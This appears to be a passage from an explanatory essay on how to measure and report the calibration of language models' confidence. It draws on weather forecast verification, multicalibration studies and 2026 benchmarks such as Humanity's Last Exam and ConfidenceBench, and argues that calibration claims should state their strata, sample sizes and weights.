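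Newer models can still be far too confident on problems at the edge of their ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average forecast was 62%, but it settled only 10%. The ECE was 51 points, about the difference between those two figures, so nearly all the error was overconfidence. The Brier score was 0.351, whereas a constant forecast of 10% would have scored about 0.09. The overconfidence is real, because the conjectures were selected by the model's forecasts and not by their outcomes, but the result applies only to problems the model rated at 50% or higher.

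By comparison, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports pooled ECEs of about 7 points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 9 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Because the models differ too, the contrast can't be attributed to the questions alone. Still, a pooled ECE of 7 points is not a reliable guide to how well calibrated a model will be on an open conjecture.

Results by subject are mixed. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), the average ECE of three models trained to judge research ranged from 10 points in communication to 20 in management. The field hardly mattered for another model, which was off by 58 to 66 points in every field. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tests how well models describe the likelihood of events in words. The subject affected most models' results, though in no consistent pattern, and made almost no difference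 for GPT-5.4.

The base rate also matters for questions about the future. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses 3,000 resolved questions in nine domains from Polymarket, a betting market. It compares each model's Brier score with that of a forecast that ignores the questions' content. If the answer is "yes" more often in some domains than in others, a model could beat that forecast just by recognising the domain, like the forecasters on Hamill and Juras's two islands. The results by category help check for this.

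### Information that a single score hides

Dey and colleagues use a simple example to show why calibration over all questions pooled together may not be enough. A model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, and 80% of the answers are correct, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But every wrong answer comes from confusing minutes with hours, so anyone who looks at the questions can predict the failures.

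They split the mean squared error of a confidence score into three parts. Write s for the score, q for the share of correct answers among those with the same score, and m for the chance that an answer is correct given everything known about the question and the answer. Then, taking averages over all answers,

squared error = average of m(1 − m) + average of (m − q)² + average of (s − q)²

The first term is noise that nobody could predict from the available information. The second is information that the score hides, because answers with the same score have different chances of being correct. The third is mapping error, the gap between the score and the observed frequency of correct answers. Relabelling the scores can remove only the mapping error.

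Suppose the model had originally given every answer a confidence of 0.9. The squared error would be 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17. Relabelling 0.9 as 0.8 removes all the mapping error and reduces the squared error to 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, the lowest that any single number can achieve. The remaining 0.16 is entirely hidden information, since m is 0 for questions that require converting minutes to hours and 1 for the rest. A method that used the question could give each answer its own m and reduce the error to zero.

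Ignoring the season adds 0.01 to the squared error of the forecaster who says 70% in both winter and summer. That 0.01 is hidden information, and the rest of the error is noise. The split between the two depends on what people can observe. If nobody could tell which questions involve minutes and hours, the 0.16 would count as noise.

Dey and colleagues also measured how much is lost in practice by relying on a single score. They trained predictors of correctness on the option probabilities and internal activity of four small models, then compared using each predictor directly with using it only to relabel the original score. On yes-or-no reading questions, direct use gave a squared error 0.012 to 0.017 lower for all four models. On science questions, it was clearly better for only one.

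Error can also fall on average while rising in one subject. Refitting one correction for harder maths problems lowered a Llama model's squared error by 0.006 overall but raised it by 0.005 in prealgebra.

Lower error does not always lead to better decisions either. If reviewing an answer carries a loss of 0.1 and accepting a wrong one a loss of 1, a user should accept only answers with at least 90% confidence. In one test, a correction lowered a Qwen model's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of accepted answers fell from 73% to zero.

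### Calibration over many overlapping groups

Correcting the scores group by group can use some of the hidden information. Multicalibration, a form of conditional calibration, requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group on a list. The groups may overlap, so a question about medical regulations counts under both medicine and law.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) describes an algorithm that adjusts any confidence score using a set of graded answers. The algorithm searches all combinations of a group and a confidence value for the largest squared gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers. It changes those scores to the observed accuracy and repeats the search until the remaining error in every group is below a limit, which is looser for small groups.

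The study used two kinds of groups. A program formed the topic groups by clustering questions with similar meaning, which gave 27 to 42 groups per question set. The other groups were based on the reasoning the model wrote before it answered. A second language model read this reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or corrected an earlier claim.

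An example from computer security shows why topics may not be enough. After calibration by topic, the answers with 70–80% confidence looked fine, with a mean confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But where the model had seriously considered more than one answer, it was right only 50.0% of the time, and otherwise 90.6%. The percentages imply 34 answers of the first kind and 53 of the second. Samples this small are weak evidence, especially in an example picked from many possible ones, so the results over whole question sets are more informative. The table gives Brier scores for Qwen3-8B on answers that the algorithm had not used:

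| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Same for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Most of the improvement came from the simplest correction, which ignores groups. Grouping questions by reasoning as well as topic reduced the score by a further 4.5% to 15%. Sorting by reasoning helped more than sorting by topic on three of the four question sets. Topic mattered most on the fourth, PopQA, which contains short factual questions.

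The benefit of correcting by topic is harder to judge within topics. On MMLU, the average squared calibration error per topic was 0.011 when all answers got the same correction and 0.008 when each topic got its own. On PopQA, the average fell from 0.041 to 0.009. For the worst MMLU topic, the error fell from 0.061 to 0.031. But the smallest topics have only about 40 test questions, and with those spread over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated predictor would score about 0.03 by chance. The test therefore can't show whether the worst topic still has a real error.

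In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) search for groups of questions with similar calibration errors instead of choosing the groups in advance. Their method learns to place such questions close together, then averages the errors among neighbours. In a simulation with three hidden groups, whose errors cancelled in the pooled reliability diagram, its estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true errors. With very small neighbourhoods, chance successes and failures could be mistaken for patterns, so they penalise neighbourhoods that are too small and check the result on separate data.

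They applied it to 12 language models and four question sets. For many combinations of model and question set, overconfidence in some regions partly cancelled out underconfidence in others when the results were pooled. For other combinations, the model's confidence was off by a similar amount in the same direction nearly everywhere, so a single correction would remove most of the error.

Multicalibration requires graded answers to questions that represent what people will ask, and the reasoning groups require a second model to read every response. A simpler version, which only measures the length of the reasoning and counts phrases such as "perhaps", achieved part of the gain. Its Brier score on MMLU was 0.118, compared with 0.127 for topics alone and 0.112 for topics with the full reasoning groups.

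The corrections also depend on the question set that supplied the graded answers. Fedorova and colleagues fitted them on one set and tested them on another, in all 12 combinations. Using reasoning groups as well as topics beat using topics alone in every combination, and beat no correction in 11. The exception was the correction fitted on PopQA and tested on MMLU, which had a Brier score of 0.269, compared with 0.233 for the uncorrected confidence and 0.112 for a correction fitted on MMLU itself. Qwen3-8B answers 21% of PopQA questions correctly and 83% of MMLU questions, so a correction fitted on PopQA makes its confidence far too low on MMLU.

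## How a language model calibration claim could name its reference population

The correction that Fedorova and colleagues fitted on PopQA made Qwen3-8B's calibration worse on MMLU. Someone who had seen only the PopQA results could call the corrected model calibrated, while the MMLU results alone would suggest it was badly overcorrected. Readers need to know which questions a calibration claim covers before they can use it.

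### Claims from 2026

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 hard academic questions, 41% of them in mathematics. Its creators, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that leading models are poorly calibrated on it. Each model gave a confidence from 0 to 100% with each answer, and another language model, o3-mini, checked the answers against the official ones. The root mean square calibration error, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, ranged from 50 points for GPT-5 to 89 for GPT-4o.

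According to the paper, contributors could submit an exact-answer question only if all the leading models of the time failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one did. The filter used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, and these four models then had calibration errors of 83 to 89 points on the test. For them, the test comes close to sorting forecasts by outcome, which makes even a calibrated forecaster look badly calibrated.

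The effect could be very large. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions, or 19%, proved too hard for the models. Suppose a single model had done the filtering, answering 81% of the questions correctly and the rest incorrectly, with 81% confidence in every answer. It would be perfectly calibrated over all the attempts, but its calibration error on the questions it got wrong would be about 81 percentage points. An error above 80 points on these questions is therefore weak evidence about the four models' calibration on any others. The example doesn't show that those models were calibrated, since that depends on how confident they were when they were right.

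Models that weren't used to filter the questions had a fairer test. The calibration errors of 50 points for GPT-5 and 72 for Gemini 2.5 Pro show real overconfidence, but only on questions that earlier models had answered wrongly. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, citing Scale AI, gives errors of 46 to 50 points for three leading models in February 2026.

*ConfidenceBench* has only 200 questions, all in English and multiple-choice, but describes them more fully. One person wrote them all, 50 for each of four types: spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, recalling a particular word from a well-known book, and questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a Madrid kiosk on a certain day. The paper also reports the gap between confidence and accuracy by type for selected models. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite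 was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and book words but slightly underconfident on the unanswerable questions, so its pooled gap understates its miscalibration.

Some claims about reliability involve no stated confidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports the company's test of Mythos 5.1 on factual questions about 41 topics. A correct answer counted as 1, an incorrect one as −1 and an abstention as 0. The card's text gives one average score for all 41 topics, 0.57. Under this scoring, a model scores best by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, so abstaining is a crude way of stating low confidence. But a model that got 57% right and abstained on the rest would have the same average as one that never abstained and got 78.5% right. The card removes this ambiguity by charting the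 shares of correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions separately.

The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The summary doesn't give the number of cases or the number of answers examined, though a later section of the card discusses overconfidence.

| | Humanity's Last Exam | *ConfidenceBench* | Factual test of Mythos 5.1 |
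|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2,500 that earlier models failed | 200 by one author, in four types | The public part of a set on 41 topics |
| Confidence | Stated percentage | Stated percentage | None, but the model may abstain |
| No usable reply | Missing confidence counts as 100% | Counts as a random guess with 25% confidence | Abstention scores zero |
| Grading | By o3-mini | By matching letters | Correct, incorrect or abstained |

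The third row, on refusals, could change a model's ranking. *ConfidenceBench* treats a refusal as a random choice among four options with 25% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated by construction. A model that is ten points overconfident on 170 questions and refuses the other 30 will therefore have a pooled gap of 8.5 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a refusal without a stated confidence would count as a wrong answer given with certainty. *ConfidenceBench* includes refusals because leaving them out would favor models that refuse the hardest questions. Either rule is defensible, but a reader has to know which one applies.

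### What a full claim would state

The list below is adapted from weather practice. It is not an existing standard for language models, and weather services often leave out some of its items.

| A full claim would state | Counterpart in weather verification |
|---|---|
| The model version and the date of the test | The forecast system and the years covered |
| How the tester obtained the confidence, and how missing values counted | Whether the probabilities are raw or corrected, and how blanks counted |
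| Who or what graded the answers, and how reliably | Which gauge or record supplied the observations |
| Where the questions came from | Which stations the analyst used and which were dropped |
| The strata, fixed before the test | Seasons, regions and lead times |
| The number of questions and the uncertainty in each stratum | The number of forecasts and a band for chance |
| The weights behind any pooled figure | Whether cities, grid points or forecasts count equally |
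| The strata that nobody tested | Blank cells in a regional table |

Most of this can fit in a caption. IRI describes the cases behind its seasonal diagrams in three sentences.

The version matters because calibration may depend on a model's size, its further training, the wording of the prompt and the sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each word), as Nakkiran and colleagues note. Anthropic's two cards are dated 24 July and 1 September 2026, less than six weeks apart. A claim about "Claude" without a version could be out of date much sooner than a claim about a weather model used for a year.

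Grading errors limit how well calibrated any model can appear. In a second audit of 200 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. If the official answers were wrong that often, a model that knew every true answer and was certain of it would look about 15 points overconfident. This could explain a calibration error of 10 or 15 points, but not one of 50. The measured rate also depends on how many reviewers must find fault with an answer. On a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, it was about 18% when several reviewers had to agree and 25% when one was enough.

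Scale AI already asks for part of this information. On its results page for *Humanity's Last Exam*, it warns that a different grading model or prompt could change some results, and encourages anyone who uses the test to document both. The page gives a margin of error for each model's accuracy but not for its calibration error. It also describes a calibrated model as one whose average confidence is close to its accuracy, which is too weak a condition. A model that gives half its answers 90% confidence and the other half 10%, and gets half of each group right, meets this condition. The calibration error used in the rankings is a stricter measure.

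*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen3 4B, a small model, on seven question sets. The error ranges from 7 points on school maths to 26 on trivia. The reported average of 16 weights the seven sets equally, so it describes a user who divides their questions equally among yes-or-no reading questions, news classification, school maths and four other kinds. The 7-point figure would be more useful to a teacher who asks only about school maths, and the 26-point figure would be more useful to a quiz writer.

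Counts let readers check the arithmetic. *ConfidenceBench* reports that a human volunteer got 88% of the maths questions right, 92% of the spatial puzzles, 56% of the book words and 28% of the unanswerable questions. With 50 questions of each type, that makes 132 correct answers out of 200, or 66%. The paper gives the overall figure as 70.5%, which would be 141 correct answers, so one of the figures must be wrong. Readers could not detect this without knowing that the groups were the same size.

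The sample size should also count questions rather than replies. *ConfidenceBench* asked each model its 50 questions three times, which shows how much results vary from run to run but doesn't make the sample 150 questions. Dey and colleagues note that several answers to one prompt often share a mistake, so their test for remaining errors treats the prompt as the unit. Readings from dozens of rain gauges wetted by the same storm are likewise not independent.

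*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a useful example of a statement about untested strata. The study fits its calibration on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applies it unchanged to another question set, NQ. It acknowledges that the method has no finite-sample guarantee after such a change of dataset.

### An invented test with 600 answers

Suppose a developer collects 600 answers to which a model gave 90% confidence. Of these, 500 are to geography questions in English, and 460 of those are right. The other 100 are to medical questions in Swahili, and 71 of those are right. The developer announces: "The model is well calibrated. When it is 90% confident, it is right 88.5% of the time."

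The 99% band that Bickel and Kim used for rain forecasts gives these results:

| Answers with 90% confidence | Right | Accuracy | 99% band around 90% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English geography | 460 of 500 | 92.0% | 86.5% to 93.5% | Pass |
| Swahili medicine | 71 of 100 | 71.0% | 82.3% to 97.7% | Fail |
| Pool | 531 of 600 | 88.5% | 86.8% to 93.2% | Pass |

The announcement is correct about the pool, but the model was wrong on 29 of the 100 Swahili medical questions, almost three times as often as its confidence implied. The band uses a normal approximation, which is slightly rough for 100 answers at 90%, but an exact calculation leads to the same conclusion. A calibrated model would get 71 or fewer right about once in ten million tests.

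The pool passes because Swahili medicine questions make up only one sixth of it. If they had made up a quarter, with the same accuracy in each group, the pool would have failed. The developer could have changed the result just by writing 50 more Swahili questions and 50 fewer English ones.

A version of the claim that named its reference population might read:

> In October 2026 the developer tested version 3 of the model on questions that geography teachers and doctors had written for the test. The model answered each question once and gave its confidence as a percentage. Two specialists graded each answer, and a third settled disagreements. These results cover only the 600 answers with a stated confidence of 90%. In English geography, 460 of 500 answers were right (92%, with a 99% interval of 89% to 95%), which is consistent with 90%. In Swahili medicine, 71 of 100 were right (99% interval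 59% to 83%), so the model was overconfident. The developer chose both groups before the test. The pooled figure of 88.5% gives English geography five times the weight of Swahili medicine, and these weights do not represent what users ask. The test did not cover medicine in English, geography in Swahili, or any other languages or subjects.

The two groups differ in both language and subject, so the model may be overconfident in Swahili, about medicine, or only about medicine in Swahili. Neither a Kenyan geography teacher nor an English doctor can tell from this test whether the problem affects them. The developer would need to test all four combinations of language and subject, just as Bickel and colleagues had to sort rain forecasts by both region and season.

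More tests also produce more false alarms. A developer who checked every combination of 20 languages and 10 subjects would run 200 tests. A perfectly calibrated model fails a 99% test about 1% of the time, so it would fail about two of the 200 by chance and have an 87% chance of failing at least one. The claim should therefore include the number of tests. A failure on Swahili medical questions is much weaker evidence of miscalibration if the developer searched 200 groups for a failure than if that group was one of two chosen in advance.

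One remedy is to widen the band so that a calibrated model has only a 1% chance of failing any test. With 200 tests, the multiplier in the band's formula rises from 2.576 to about 4.06. The Swahili result, 6.3 standard errors from 90%, still fails. But a stratum of 100 questions would now fail only if its accuracy were below 78%, so a model with a true accuracy of 80% would usually pass. When new questions are easy to get, a better remedy is to keep the narrower band and retest every failing stratum on fresh questions.

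### Easy and hard questions in one pool

Like calibration, how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones depends on the mix of questions. A user may want to know this in order to check only the doubtful answers. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with 95% confidence and gets 95 right, and answers 100 hard questions with 30% confidence and gets 30 right. It is perfectly calibrated on both sets, but its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either set, because every answer in a set has the same confidence.

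In the pool, confidence appears to separate right answers from wrong ones very well. The usual measure of this is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Of the 125 right answers, 76% are to easy questions, and of the 75 wrong ones, 93% are to hard questions. The area is 0.85 in the pool but 0.5 in each set, and the Brier skill score is 45% in the pool but zero in each set. Hamill and Juras's two-island example shows the same effect, with differences in climate rather than difficulty.

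The 0.85 would mislead a researcher who asks only hard questions and plans to check the least certain tenth of the answers, because those answers would be no more likely to be wrong than the rest.

The human volunteer's results in *ConfidenceBench* suggest how large the effect can be. The volunteer had a Brier score of 0.105. Always forecasting the volunteer's overall accuracy of 66% would score 0.224, and against that baseline the volunteer's skill is 53%. Forecasting the volunteer's accuracy on each type of question would score 0.157, and against that baseline the skill is only 33%. The exact numbers are uncertain because of the mismatch in the volunteer's totals, but a substantial part of the apparent skill comes from knowing which types of question are harder, for example that kiosk colours are harder than arithmetic.

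Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models adjust their confidence to difficulty much better than chat models do. A test that mixes easy and hard questions could therefore make a reasoning model look much better at judging individual answers when it is mainly better at recognising a hard set. Computing the measure within each set avoids this. *Know When You're Wrong* does so for Qwen3 4B and finds areas between 0.75 and 0.86, so that model's confidence separates right from wrong answers within each of the seven sets.

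### How far question strata resemble weather strata

A model's pooled accuracy at 90% confidence is a weighted average over strata, like the frequency of rain after a 90% forecast. The choice of strata takes more judgement. These are the closest counterparts:

| Weather | Language models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Station or region | Language or subject | A station has coordinates, but subjects overlap |
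| Season | Date of the facts in the question | Winter returns every year, but a date does not |
| Lead time | Time until a forecast question resolves | Applies only to questions about the future |
| Type of event | Answer format | Changing the format can also change how one obtains the confidence |

Lead time is the best match, because a question about next year's election has a horizon just as a forecast for next week does. The date of the facts is less like season, because seasons recur. An analyst who finds a fault in winter forecasts can check it again next winter, but "events of last month" will soon be a different set of events, and the model may have been replaced. Questions about events before and after a model's knowledge cutoff, which Anthropic gives as June 2026 for Mythos 5.1, could still be tested separately.

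A question about the patent on a malaria drug could belong to medicine, law or business, so two people sorting the same questions by subject would get somewhat different groups. Allowing groups to overlap, as multicalibration does, removes the need to choose one subject per question, but a calibration claim still needs a sorting rule that others can apply. Sorting by language can also be ambiguous, as with a Swahili question full of English drug names.

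A larger difference is how the cases arise. A weather service can check its forecasts almost every day at the same stations, whatever the weather, so its test cases are nearly the same as the cases the public cares about. For a language model, someone has to choose the test questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* contains questions chosen to be too hard for existing models, and *ConfidenceBench* contains types of question chosen to expose different kinds of error. Neither set is a sample of what people ask. A good result in a "medicine" stratum is therefore a result for the medical questions in that test, and a doctor has to judge how closely they resemble the ones that come up in practice.

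Graders and rain gauges both make mistakes, but a gauge's mistakes don't tend to match the forecast's. A language model that grades another model may share some of that model's errors. It would then mark some wrong answers as correct, making the graded model look better calibrated than it is.

Language models are in one respect easier to check than seasonal forecasting models. A weather centre needs years of past conditions and a great deal of computing to rerun a new seasonal model, but a developer can put the same questions to each new version of a language model. However, the new version may have seen the answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* separately lists models released after its questions became public, because their developers had access to the questions. Private questions, such as those in *ConfidenceBench*, reduce this risk, but then outsiders can't inspect the questions behind the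 claim.

### Objections

A calibration claim has to list its strata because any stratum can be divided further. Medical questions in Swahili, for example, divide into malaria and heart disease, then into diagnosis and treatment, and a critic can always ask for one more division. Dey and colleagues accept a similar limit in their audit, which detects only errors associated with features the tester has declared beforehand.

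In practice, the cost of grading limits how many strata a developer can test. To have an 80% chance of detecting that answers given with 90% confidence are right only 80% of the time, a test with a 99% band needs about 125 independent answers. Testing a hundred strata would therefore take about 12,500 graded answers at that one confidence level. Testing the average gap between confidence and accuracy across all levels would take far fewer, but overconfidence at some levels could then cancel underconfidence at others. With a limited budget, it makes sense to test the strata where many people rely on the answers or where mistakes do most harm, and to add the rest to the list of untested strata so that critics can see them.

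The second objection is that the population that matters most is what users actually ask, and a company can't publish their private conversations. But it can publish rates. In its documentation for GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimates what share of the model's outputs would violate each of its content rules, based on the observed distribution of conversations with users. Those figures concern safety, not calibration, but they show that a company can describe private usage without releasing the conversations.

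Calibration would be harder to measure on real questions, because they come without official answers. The company would have to pay experts to grade a sample, and outsiders would have to trust the sampling and the grading. It would be cheaper to test the model on public questions in each stratum and publish only each stratum's share of usage.

Even if the company keeps those shares secret, users can apply their own. Suppose 90% of the answers that a clinic receives with 90% confidence are about medicine in Swahili and the rest are about geography in English. The clinic can expect about 73% of these answers to be right (0.9 × 71% + 0.1 × 92%), as long as its questions resemble those in the test. The weights have to be shares of the answers with 90% confidence, not of all questions, since the model may state that confidence more often in one stratum than in the other. A clinic can count these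 shares from its own records, but it can't do the calculation if the company publishes only the pooled figure of 88.5%.

The last objection is that the frequency of right answers in a stratum doesn't determine the probability that one particular answer is right. If 71 of 100 Swahili medical answers were right, a given answer might still have a 95% chance of being right if it concerns a common drug and a 40% chance if it concerns a rare disease. Dey and colleagues' example of minutes and hours is an extreme case of this.

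This objection is correct, but it applies even more to the pooled figure, which ignores even the language and the subject. For someone who knows only that the model gave 90% confidence to a Swahili answer about medicine, 71% is a better estimate than 90% of the chance that the answer is right. Over the 100 answers in the example, replacing 90% with 71% lowers the Brier score from 0.242 to 0.206. A doctor who recognises the rare disease should trust the answer less than that. The claim should therefore report that 71 of 100 such answers were right, not that the next one has a 71% chance of being right.
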